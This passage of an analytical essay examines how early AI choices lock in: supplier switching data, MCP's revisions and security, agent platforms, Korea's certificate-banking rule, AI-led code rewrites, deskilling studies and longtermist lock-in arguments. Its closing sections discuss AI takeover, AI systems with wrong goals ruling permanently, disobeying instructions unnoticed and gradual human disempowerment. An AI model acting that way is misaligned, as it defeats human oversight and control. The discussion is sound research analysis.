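Kim's sample consists of open-source projects and can miss developers who left for a rival long before their model was retired. Business payments show more movement. In January 2026, 19.5% of the American customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that by October the shares were 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI, and that the share paying SpaceXAI had risen from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month.

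Anthropic took the lead without OpenAI losing its customers, because businesses bought from both. In January, 16% of the businesses paid both companies. By October at least 28.6% did, because the shares paying each company add up to 85.4% and only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI at all. Arthur's model leaves out the possibility of buying both, and a newcomer has a much better chance when customers can add its product without giving up the old one.

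About 4% of each supplier's business customers cancelled each month, according to Ramp's January figures. At that rate, 39% would be gone after a year. But a small shop and a large bank count equally in these figures, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue. We therefore can't learn much from the payment data about whether the largest customers could leave.

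A company that pays two suppliers also can't necessarily replace one with the other. Demirer and colleagues studied companies that used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. More than half used only one model in a given month. Among those using several in June 2025, most gave one model over 90% of the work. Azure customers at the time mostly used OpenAI's models, so the second model often came from the same supplier as the first.

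Switching AI suppliers in the middle of a job can be expensive. Suppliers keep a temporary copy, or cache, of text that a model has already processed and charge much less to use it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the price of continuing a conversation from one supplier's cache with the price of sending it afresh to another. The new supplier charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and about 26 times as much for 200,000, even though it was 44% to 47% cheaper than the first supplier when both started without a cache. A company can avoid most of this extra cost by finishing the current job before it switches.

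### Can a popular protocol still be repaired?

If ten agents each needed a separate connector for each of a hundred tools, developers would have to build 1,000 connectors. With a shared interface, they would only have to add support once to each agent and each tool, or 110 times in total.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such an interface. A year later, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), its software kits had more than 97 million monthly downloads, and about 10,000 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, were active. Automated downloads can inflate the first figure. Support from Anthropic's rivals is better evidence of success, and by then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all worked with MCP.

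In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that looks after shared software. The new foundation began with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block, and it soon announced 97 more members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). This is one way to get an open interface promoted even though nobody can profit from owning it. Anthropic paid for the early promotion and gave up ownership once its rivals were using the protocol.

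MCP spread before its security features were finished. The first version had no standard way to control who could use a remote server. A revision in March 2025 added one based on OAuth, a widely used system that lets one program act for a user in another without the user's password. A revision in June 2025 required agents to specify which server an access token was for, which made it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token that worked elsewhere.

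The largest revision of MCP came on July 28, 2026. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that Anthropic had designed MCP for a single application talking to a program on the same computer, where keeping a connection open made sense. Online services kept this design although it suited them badly. An agent had to open a session and include the session ID in later requests, so a service running on many machines had to send each request to the machine holding that session or share session records between machines. In the new version, each request contains everything needed to answer it, so any machine can respond. The new version also tightens authorisation.

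All four main software kits supported the new version by the end of the first day, according to Kale (2026) in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. That is quick for a protocol with thousands of servers. It was possible partly because many developers use these kits instead of writing their own protocol code, so a few teams could do much of the work for everyone.

Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, argues that the revision also moves security work from the protocol to individual developers. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) notes that other parts of the system must now track unfinished work and handle repeated requests. The maintainers can publish better rules in a day but can't make thousands of server owners apply them. Railway had the same difficulty with its broad access tokens.

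So far, wide adoption hasn't stopped people from repairing MCP, which had five dated versions in its first 21 months. But the pace may slow, because a new policy gives developers 12 months before the maintainers remove an old feature. This is fair to companies that rely on the feature, but it also keeps mistakes in use for longer.

MCP is also easier to leave than a railway gauge, because a developer can stop using it for one tool without waiting for others. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) recalls that Skills, another Anthropic invention, partly eclipsed MCP in late 2025. A skill is a set of instructions for a particular task. Developers had realised that an agent able to run ordinary commands could reach most services directly, without MCP. Willison came back to MCP partly because its tools are easier to audit and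 control than an agent with free use of a computer and the internet.

Other shared formats mostly complement MCP. Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI contributed to the new foundation, is a file that gives coding agents instructions about a project.

In February 2026 NIST, the US national standards institute, also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. It asked for comments on security by March 9 and on agents' identity and authorisation by April 2, and planned meetings with particular industries from April. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the initiative will look at how to limit an agent's permissions and record its actions.

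MCP's maintainers published their redesign less than four months after the second deadline. A public institute that consults this widely is unlikely to design a replacement before companies have settled on something. It could help more with agent identity, because a company needs to recognise agents from many suppliers and no single supplier can decide how that is done.

### What stays behind on the platform

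A company's adjustments build up in its agent platform, the product that runs its agents. For example, the tour company's agent might have learned that one hotel confirms bookings only by phone. If nobody wrote that down elsewhere, the company loses it when it leaves the platform. Even if the platform can export its memory as text, another agent may use that text differently.

The evidence on memory comes mainly from individual users. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Google's Gemini for hobbies because its memory already included their love of birds, and teaching another model would have taken too much effort. But memory doesn't necessarily tie people to one product for everything. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82.4% of 170 active users surveyed had used at least two AI models. The respondents were unusually keen on technology, so the share in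 the general population is probably lower.

Permissions are also awkward to move. Claude Code, for example, stores its users' standing permissions in its own format, so someone switching to another agent has to translate them, and a small mistake could let the new agent delete files that the old one was barred from deleting. Starting with an empty list would be safer but would bring back many of the approval prompts that people wrote the rules to avoid.

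A company's evaluation set, the test cases it uses to check an AI's work, can make leaving a vendor easier or harder, depending on where it is stored. If the tour company keeps 200 past bookings with the correct outcomes in its own files, it can test a rival's agent on them in an afternoon. But if the cases and their scores exist only on the supplier's platform, the company may lose them when it needs to compare the two agents.

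OpenAI's Assistants API stored conversations and ran tools for developers, so leaving it meant rewriting an application instead of changing a model's name. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting it down on August 26, 2026. Kim estimates that only 13% of migrations came after the shutdown, compared with 89% when Anthropic retired models with 60 to 114 days' notice. The need for a rewrite may also have made developers plan ahead, but across the retirements Kim studied, longer notice generally went with fewer late migrations.

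Since September 12, 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers. As adopted in 2023, the act lets a supplier require at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible, and must give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve data. Suppliers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027 they may charge nothing.

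The Act covers software that customers use over the internet, so it probably applies to many agent platforms. Customers can take the data they put in or generated by using the service, but suppliers can keep their trade secrets. The tour company could probably demand the text of its agent's memories, but not the method for choosing when to use each one. Suppliers must help a customer reach an equivalent level of service only for basic computing, such as servers and storage. For other services, they mainly have to provide open interfaces and usable export files.

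Staff learn how to phrase requests for one agent and which mistakes to expect from it, and a company can't export these habits when it changes vendors. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that experienced users of AI models were more likely than less experienced users to keep using a newly adopted model, at every point over twelve weeks. They may stay because they would lose skill by leaving, or they may choose better models in the first place.

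Workflows make a company depend on AI in general more than on one supplier. If the tour company has let its cancellations clerks go, it can switch agents without hiring anyone, but to stop using agents for cancellations it would have to hire and train people again. Changing supplier may strengthen the workflow, because the company will look for a new agent that fits the way it already works.

### How a rule tied a country to one browser

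The Data Act is meant to make leaving easier, but South Korea's online banking rules made it harder for about two decades. The rules grew out of a reasonable decision to develop a Korean encryption method. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so browsers sold abroad used keys of only 40 and later 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A Korean government agency developed its own 128-bit method, SEED, in 1998, according to *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011).

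The next year the government launched a national system of digital certificates, which customers used to prove their identity and sign transactions. Twenty banks offered online services based on it by the end of 2000. Browsers couldn't use SEED or create the required signatures, so customers had to install extra software. Most people already used Internet Explorer, so banks built that software with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in that browser.

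The United States relaxed its export limits in 2000, which removed the original reason for a separate system. But Korean regulators made the certificates compulsory for online banking in 2002 and for online share trading in 2003. In 2010 Korean banks still didn't support Firefox, Safari or Chrome.

The banks chose ActiveX because Internet Explorer was popular, but that doesn't explain why they kept it. Internet Explorer had also dominated in Britain and the United States, but banks there used encryption built into every major browser, so their customers could move to Firefox or Chrome when those appeared. A Korean bank that wanted to give its customers the same choice couldn't simply drop the certificates.

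User preference doesn't seem to explain why the system lasted either. Kim, Huh and Anderson surveyed 80 volunteers who had used both Korean and foreign online banking, and 56 preferred the foreign services, mainly because they were simpler and followed web standards. The exact share means little because the respondents were volunteers. Some of those who preferred the Korean services thought these felt safer, although the researchers found that the extra software added only modest protection.

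Getting out took another decade. *Non-MS tools to be used for e-banking* (Kim, 2010) reported that by June 2010 the government was admitting that the system had been a mistake. It stopped requiring the certificates for online banking in 2015, but more than 35 million were still in circulation in 2016, according to Standards University, and many websites still expected customers to have one. In 2017 the incoming government promised to remove ActiveX from all its own sites by 2020, according to The Nation Thailand's *Can Korea successfully ditch ActiveX once and for all?*

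In May 2020, 21 years after the certificates were introduced, parliament voted to end their special legal status (Bu and Kim, *Year-end Tax Settlement with Fingerprint Recognition?*). The change took effect on December 10, but banks were already rushing to develop their own replacements that summer (Lee 2020). Their haste suggests that the law had been holding back alternatives, while the slow decline after 2015 suggests that by then habit and existing websites were also keeping the system in place.

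Korea's certificate requirement tied the country to Microsoft's browser without mentioning Microsoft. It required a method that browsers lacked, and banks complied in the cheapest way available. A rule that made every AI agent prove its identity with one particular kind of credential could have a similar effect if only one or two platforms supported it. Regulators could reduce the risk by specifying what the check must achieve, accepting any method that achieves it, and setting a date to review the rule. A review in Korea in 2001 would have found that the original reason for the requirement no longer applied.

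### How long will each layer hold its users?

Hardly any company will still depend on today's models in 2030, because suppliers will have retired most of them. Companies will stay with their suppliers for longer, but those buying models will often stay because they are satisfied rather than locked in. In software, better products have usually overtaken their rivals. Lock-in would look more likely if monthly cancellations fell well below 4% and fewer businesses paid for two suppliers.

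MCP, or something that works with it, will probably still connect agents to tools in ten years, although its individual versions may last only a year or two. Companies can accept this long dependence on MCP as long as the maintainers keep fixing faults. A better warning sign than MCP's market share would be a known security flaw that the maintainers leave in place because too many servers depend on it.

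Platforms are the products a company is most likely to find it can't afford to leave. Switching becomes more expensive with every memory and permission that exists only in the supplier's product, so companies will spend least if they keep copies of memories, test cases and the reasons for each permission in ordinary files from the start. AI agents may soon do much of the translation between platforms, but they can't translate information that the company never received. The Data Act should remove switching fees in Europe from January 2027, but this will help less than it might seem if most of the cost is in rebuilding and retraining.

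A company will often keep its workflow longer than its supplier, and no law on switching suppliers covers workflows. The tour company could replace its model, protocol and platform by 2030 and still have nobody who knows how to cancel a booking by hand.

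## Does AI make early choices easier or harder to undo?

AI is likely to make the software behind a practice easier to change, but it may make the practice itself harder to leave. AI agents can now do much of the technical work of replacing an early choice, such as rewriting a program or moving a company's rules to another supplier's product. They help less when the obstacle is a contract, a law or a shortage of people who can still do the job, and heavy use of AI may make that shortage worse.

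### Rewriting software has become cheap

Programmers have long avoided rewriting large programs, because a rewrite could take years and give users nothing new. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, was 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI agents supervised by one engineer rewrote it in 11 days in May 2026. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, and that the project would never have devoted that much time to it.

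The agents worked in a fixed cycle in which one copy of Claude translated a piece of code, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another fixed them. Sumner tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

GitHub took longer, about three and a half months, to rebuild the runtime of its Copilot agent, the program that runs the agent's sessions and tools, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing the product throughout, with 135 releases in all. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot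 Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates connected the new runtime to other software and reviewed the work, although GitHub promoted it as the work of one engineer.

Agents can also remove smaller leftovers, such as old feature flags. These are switches that turn a new feature on for some users, and programmers often forget to remove them. Uber's AI system has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines of code, with people reviewing the changes, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). After the Bun rewrite, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

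### What the rewrites needed

Bun's programmers could check the rewrite with their existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. The old program also defined most of what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex argues that this is why rewrites suit agents so well, but warns that agents tend to miss undocumented behavior in the old system.

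Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One line of code worked in the debugging version but vanished from the released version, because two commands that look almost the same in Zig and Rust behave differently. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the tests with a million lines of unreviewed code when those tests had missed so many bugs in the old program. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the objection is fair for anything the tests don't cover. Sumner did read a lot of the new code, and passing the old tests means more for a port than for a new product, because a port only has to match a program that people already use.

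Most companies' old systems would be harder to rewrite. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) explains that an old system's code no longer fully describes how it behaves, because workarounds and other teams' expectations exist outside it. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise several million lines in months. Anthropic, which owns Bun, and GitHub also both sell coding agents, and companies rarely advertise failed rewrites. The Bun and GitHub cases show that cheap rewrites are possible, but we can't tell from them how often one would succeed.

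A company that counts on AI to undo a bad choice also needs access to a good enough AI when it makes the change. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls later made Fable unavailable for a time. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies of this kind as AI takes over more software production, because whoever controls the AI will influence who can still build and change software.

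### The practice can survive the rewrite

New software doesn't necessarily mean a new practice. Claude Code runs on Bun, and since June 17 it has used the Rust version. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". The switch didn't affect what Claude Code could do without approval. Anthropic changed that separately in August, through a default setting.

Software rewrites usually have to keep whatever other people rely on. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes moving the blogging program DasBlog to a newer Microsoft framework, a job that began in 2017. Old web addresses and existing passwords still had to work. An AI agent could have written the code sooner, but it would have had to meet the same requirements. Railways kept their gauge through many generations of trains for much the same reason. AI may even remove some of the pressure to replace old interfaces by making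 it easier to fit new software to them.

### What happens to people's skills

An organisation that wants to bring back human approval, or just to check its AI's work, needs people who know how to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI, a rate about a fifth lower. The drop is worrying because these were experienced doctors, but the study wasn't randomised, and different patients or heavier workloads could explain part of it.

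People who learn a job with AI may never fully acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They also weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

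Better design may prevent some of the harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise mathematics. Access to an ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had never had a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the lower exam scores.

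None of these studies followed people for years, so we can't tell from them how far skills would eventually fall or how quickly practice would restore them. But staff turnover alone could make it hard to go back. If 10% of an office's staff leave each year and their replacements learn the job with AI, after seven years fewer than half the staff will ever have done it without AI.

It also matters which skill people lose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Understanding the task made a bigger difference. When a session ran into trouble, experts achieved verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing code in 19% of those troubled sessions, compared with 5%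 to 7% for everyone else.

An AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so these figures are rough. They suggest that a company can get by with less ability to write code by hand, but it still needs to understand what the code is for. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond the novice level, so keeping a few people with a working knowledge of each job might be enough. Engineers can also now replace software without being able to read the replacement. Danjou, an engineer, helped move a tool to Rust and admitted in the title of his account that he can't write Rust.

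### When AI improves the old way of working

AI can entrench an existing method just by making it more productive. Suppose a company's booking process costs $40,000 a year to run and a better one would cost $25,000. If switching costs $60,000, it pays for itself in four years. AI could change that in several ways:

| What AI does | Yearly saving from switching | Cost of switching | Time to pay back |
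|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15,000 | $60,000 | 4 years |
| Halves both running costs and cuts the switching cost by 90% | $7,500 | $6,000 | Under 10 months |
| Halves both running costs only | $7,500 | $60,000 | 8 years |
| Halves the old process's cost only | None; the old process is $5,000 cheaper | $60,000 | Never |

When AI improves both processes, it makes switching more attractive only if it cuts the cost of switching by a larger percentage than it cuts the saving. That may well happen if the cost is mostly programming, but is less likely if it is mostly retraining. In the last row, the company would keep its current process even if switching were free, although the better process might regain its advantage once AI learned to work with it.

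Mabrok (2026) raises a similar concern about science in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. Researchers tend to take the next available improvement, and training, journals and funding reward work within established frameworks. A field can therefore settle on a method that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. Mabrok lists AI among the ways to explore alternatives but warns that it could also strengthen lock-in.

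Some evidence suggests that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The narrowing is small, but it fits the idea that AI draws people towards problems with plenty of existing data.

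Coding agents also tend to use popular tools. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist et al., 2025) tested language models on programming tasks that didn't specify a language. The models chose Python for 90% to 97% of the standard test problems. For new projects that needed high speed, where Python is a poor fit, they still chose it 58% of the time and never chose Rust.

Users will often leave the choice of tools to the agent. In Anthropic's study, they made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, a category that includes which language to write in. A company can therefore end up dependent on a tool because its agent picked it. Newer models may choose better, and Bun shows that agents can work in Rust when asked. But if later models learn from the code that agents write, popular tools will have an even larger advantage, much as in Arthur's model.

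Companies may also standardise their software so that agents can maintain it more easily. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes an agent that makes the same change across thousands of Spotify's code repositories, and a push to make those repositories more alike. Standardisation should make the next change easier, but it leaves fewer teams trying alternatives that others could copy.

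### How many organisations have yet to choose?

Most European firms hadn't started using AI when Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, last published a count. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2025) reported that 20.0% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones. Ramp's figure of 56.8% for October 2026 is much higher, but its American customers probably buy new technology sooner than most firms. Eurostat also counts many kinds of AI, so the share of firms that let agents take actions must be smaller.

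Programming is much further along in adopting AI agents. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity from coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. The Decoder reported that software work also dominated agent activity on Anthropic's API in early 2026.

In Arthur's model, the window depends on the number of adoptions, so fast growth can close it before most firms have adopted. In an industry of 10,000 firms, growth at the pace Eurostat found would add 650 AI users a year. That is more than the average of 400 adoptions that tipped the market for log formats in the earlier example, yet 8,000 firms still wouldn't be using AI. By the time they started, a small minority, perhaps mostly programmers, would have settled the standard.

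Firms don't need to make the same choices as each other about some practices, such as how long to keep logs or which actions need a person's approval. Because adoption is low, most of these choices are still open, although a supplier's default may settle many of them.

### How fast will organisations change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot were verifiable tasks, since tests could show whether the new code worked. A hospital has no such test for whether it has divided responsibility well between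 its doctors and its AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster future, in which AI systems become better than the best human programmers and then take over AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives within about a year. Slow adoption by other organisations would do little to delay this, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change.

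New firms could also build their workflows around AI from the start. OpenAI describes a project that began with no human-written code, in which three engineers directing its Codex agent produced about a million lines in five months. A firm that starts this way has no old workflow to protect, just as the owners of new electric factories had no overhead shafts to write off.

Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research is mostly work that machines can check themselves. If it is, progress inside a few companies could speed up dramatically while most organisations carried on at their usual pace. Mistakes would then be harder to correct, because firms could adopt new kinds of agents in large numbers before courts and legislatures had dealt with the old ones.

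For delegation, record-keeping and liability, Kapoor and colleagues' view seems the better guide to the next few years. Even Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that "change management still sets the pace", although Anthropic has every reason to emphasise speed. In other words, agents may finish the code in months, but people still have to approve it and learn to work with it. The view would look weaker if firms run by a few people and many agents began taking large market shares in banking, health care or law, and not just in software.

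### Which obstacles will AI remove?

AI should help most with removing technical obstacles. An agent could find every script that uses one of Railway's over-broad tokens, replace the token with a narrower one and test the result, tedious work that customers might otherwise put off for years. Within a few years, programming costs alone probably won't justify keeping a bad system that has good tests. Companies without such tests would benefit from writing them while they still have staff who know how the system should behave.

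The human obstacles to undoing early choices are likely to grow. The Polish study suggests that skills can decline within months, and hiring and training replacements can take years. This matters less if AI becomes so reliable that nobody needs to return the work to people, but a company needs skilled people to check whether AI is that reliable.

Whether AI makes a contract clause easier to change depends on why the clause has lasted. The *pari passu* clause survived in government bonds partly because no law firm wanted to pay for improving it. AI could make that work cheap by comparing thousands of contracts and drafting a replacement, though investors might still distrust unfamiliar wording. AI would do much less to remove a cap on damages, because the supplier knows what the cap is worth and has to agree to any change.

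Laws will probably be the least affected. An agent can draft an amendment in minutes, but legislators still have to vote for it, and the industry that benefits from the old law can use agents to defend it. AI might help by finding obscure laws that no longer serve their purpose and last only because people have stopped paying attention to them, but a legislator would still have to care enough to act.

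## Could a practice that lasts only years matter for centuries?

Most of today's choices about AI permissions, logs and contracts will probably not matter in 2200. A few might, if they are still in force when much more capable AI arrives and they affect who controls it or what outsiders can learn about it. Such a practice could disappear soon afterwards and still matter, as long as the arrangement it helped create lasts.

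### Why most effects fade

A common objection to planning for the distant future is that later events swamp or cancel the effects of present choices. The philosopher David Thorstad supports this objection in *The scope of longtermism* with studies of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, the most heavily bombed areas didn't differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. By this reasoning, the effects of an AI deployment practice such as a permission setting should fade much sooner than those of an atomic bomb.

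Thorstad accepts that there may be exceptions, such as lasting damage to trust and incomes in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest, but notes that many of these findings are controversial. He also points out that the atomic bombings ended a major war, so they could have had lasting political effects even though the cities recovered.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls later events that cancel an action's effect "exogenous nullifying events." Such events often undo permission settings and contract terms. Anthropic has already replaced Claude Code's approve-everything default, and companies can renegotiate a contract when it expires.

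An effect with a 50% chance of surviving each century has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) uses this kind of compounding to argue that nobody can justifiably expect to have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. The argument is much weaker against claims about the next two or three centuries.

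MacAskill points out that people who worry about AI taking over can't rely too heavily on the objection. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. Calling that a disaster for the distant future requires judging that its civilisation would be worse than ours, and the objection is supposed to rule out such judgements.

### What advanced AI could change

In the same essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future if its causes are about to disappear. A roulette ball, for example, is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors wanted different things, and rivals or new technologies overturned what they had built.

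*AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI might remove these causes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They ask what an institution would need to pursue the same goals for a very long time.

The institution would have to preserve its goals. An AI system that had learned the views of a constitution's drafters in detail could tell later judges what the drafters would have thought about a new technology, which the written text can't do. The institution could protect that system by keeping copies in many places and correcting copying errors.

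The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have ambitions of their own, which AI systems might lack. If the systems' goals drifted as they learned, the institution could start up an original copy, explain the new situation to it and follow its judgement.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. But the three authors think an institution could last at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means to defend itself.

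They are confident about storage and defence but less sure that anyone could keep AI systems loyal for so long. They claim only that such an institution would be possible, not that people are likely to build one. If people kept building more capable AI without learning to control it, the likely result would be permanent rule by AI systems with the wrong goals.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. He also expects competition to continue unless one power takes over the world, and he thinks such a takeover is much less likely than MacAskill does.

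Consulting an original copy partly answers Hanson's first point, since no firm today can ask its founder's younger self for advice. But it doesn't address competition, so the argument depends heavily on one institution or alliance becoming dominant. MacAskill thinks, however, that several powers could also reach a lasting balance if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

### How ten years could become centuries

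Lock-in that lasts centuries could be built in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

It works only if each stage is safer than the one before. Suppose the government had a 20% chance of losing power at every stage. Its chance of surviving five stages, or 310 years, would be about one in three, and its chance of surviving ten would be about one in ten. But if the risk halved at each stage, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, its chance of surviving would stay above about 65% however many stages there were.

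Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the risks would decline over time because the institution could improve its technology and learn from experience. But past governments also had strong reasons to make themselves safer, and most still fell. The claim that AI would change this is the weakest part of the argument.

In MacAskill's judgement, the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future could only be very good or very bad, with equal chances, a fall of a third would leave a well-informed observer about 79% sure which it would be. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking over, such as one country becoming dominant or people settling space. Deployment practices could account for only a small part of the fall.

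### From a permission setting to a lasting outcome

An ordinary practice could contribute to one of these events if it survived until much more capable AI arrived and influenced who controlled that AI or what people could observe about it, and if the resulting arrangement lasted.

Surviving that long may be easier than the wash-out objection suggests, because the practice itself doesn't have to last for centuries. By a rough estimate, half of all versions of technical standards are gone after 15 years. At that rate, a practice would have a 63% chance of lasting ten years but only a 1% chance of lasting a hundred. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, will start within ten years.

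It also matters whether the same thing would have happened anyway. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) discusses this question under the term "contingency". The table below multiplies the chances for five practices. All figures are illustrative guesses, and every row also assumes a 10% chance that the arrangement becomes durable.

| Practice | Still in force when much more capable AI arrives | Shapes who controls that AI or what people can observe | Things would have gone differently without it | Chance of a lasting difference |
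|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's permission default | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The general habit of approving fewer actions | 80% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Rules on who may see AI logs | 60% | 20% | 40% | About 1 in 200 |
| A legal cap on AI suppliers' liability | 70% | 3% | 40% | About 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on a few agent platforms | 30% | 20% | 30% | About 1 in 550 |

A supplier can replace a permission default overnight, so the default itself is not locked in. The wider habit of approving fewer actions is likely to last, but competition would probably have produced it whatever any one company did. A liability cap could last for decades, but it mainly determines who pays for harm and would affect control of AI only indirectly, perhaps by making developers less careful.

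Agent platforms matter more because the companies that run them hold other organisations' permissions and memories, and could end up with a good deal of control over what AI does. Rules on access to logs rank highest because they may last a long time and determine whether outsiders could notice an AI system disobeying its instructions, or a small group using one to gain power.

Halving each of a row's four chances would divide its total by 16, so the order of the rows is more useful than the totals. Even the order depends on guesses about how much each practice shapes control.

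The odds are much better for practices inside the companies that build the most capable AI. Suppose the rule on logs applied at the first company whose AI could do most AI research by itself. If that raised the chance of affecting who controls advanced AI to 60% and the chance of durability to 30%, the overall chance would be about 1 in 23. A tour company's log settings have almost no chance of affecting who controls advanced AI.

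### Could many small delegations add up?

Estimating the odds for each practice separately could miss their combined effect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. A government that depends on workers for taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy. As AI becomes able to do more of people's work, companies and governments that don't hand that work to AI fall behind those that do. People then have less to bargain with, and their votes and consumer choices give them less control over institutions. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, as when companies that no longer need many workers press a government to change the law in their favour.

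If the tour company kept its cancellations clerks, the danger would not measurably shrink. It comes from thousands of organisations making the same reasonable decision, so any remedy would probably have to cover many of them at once.
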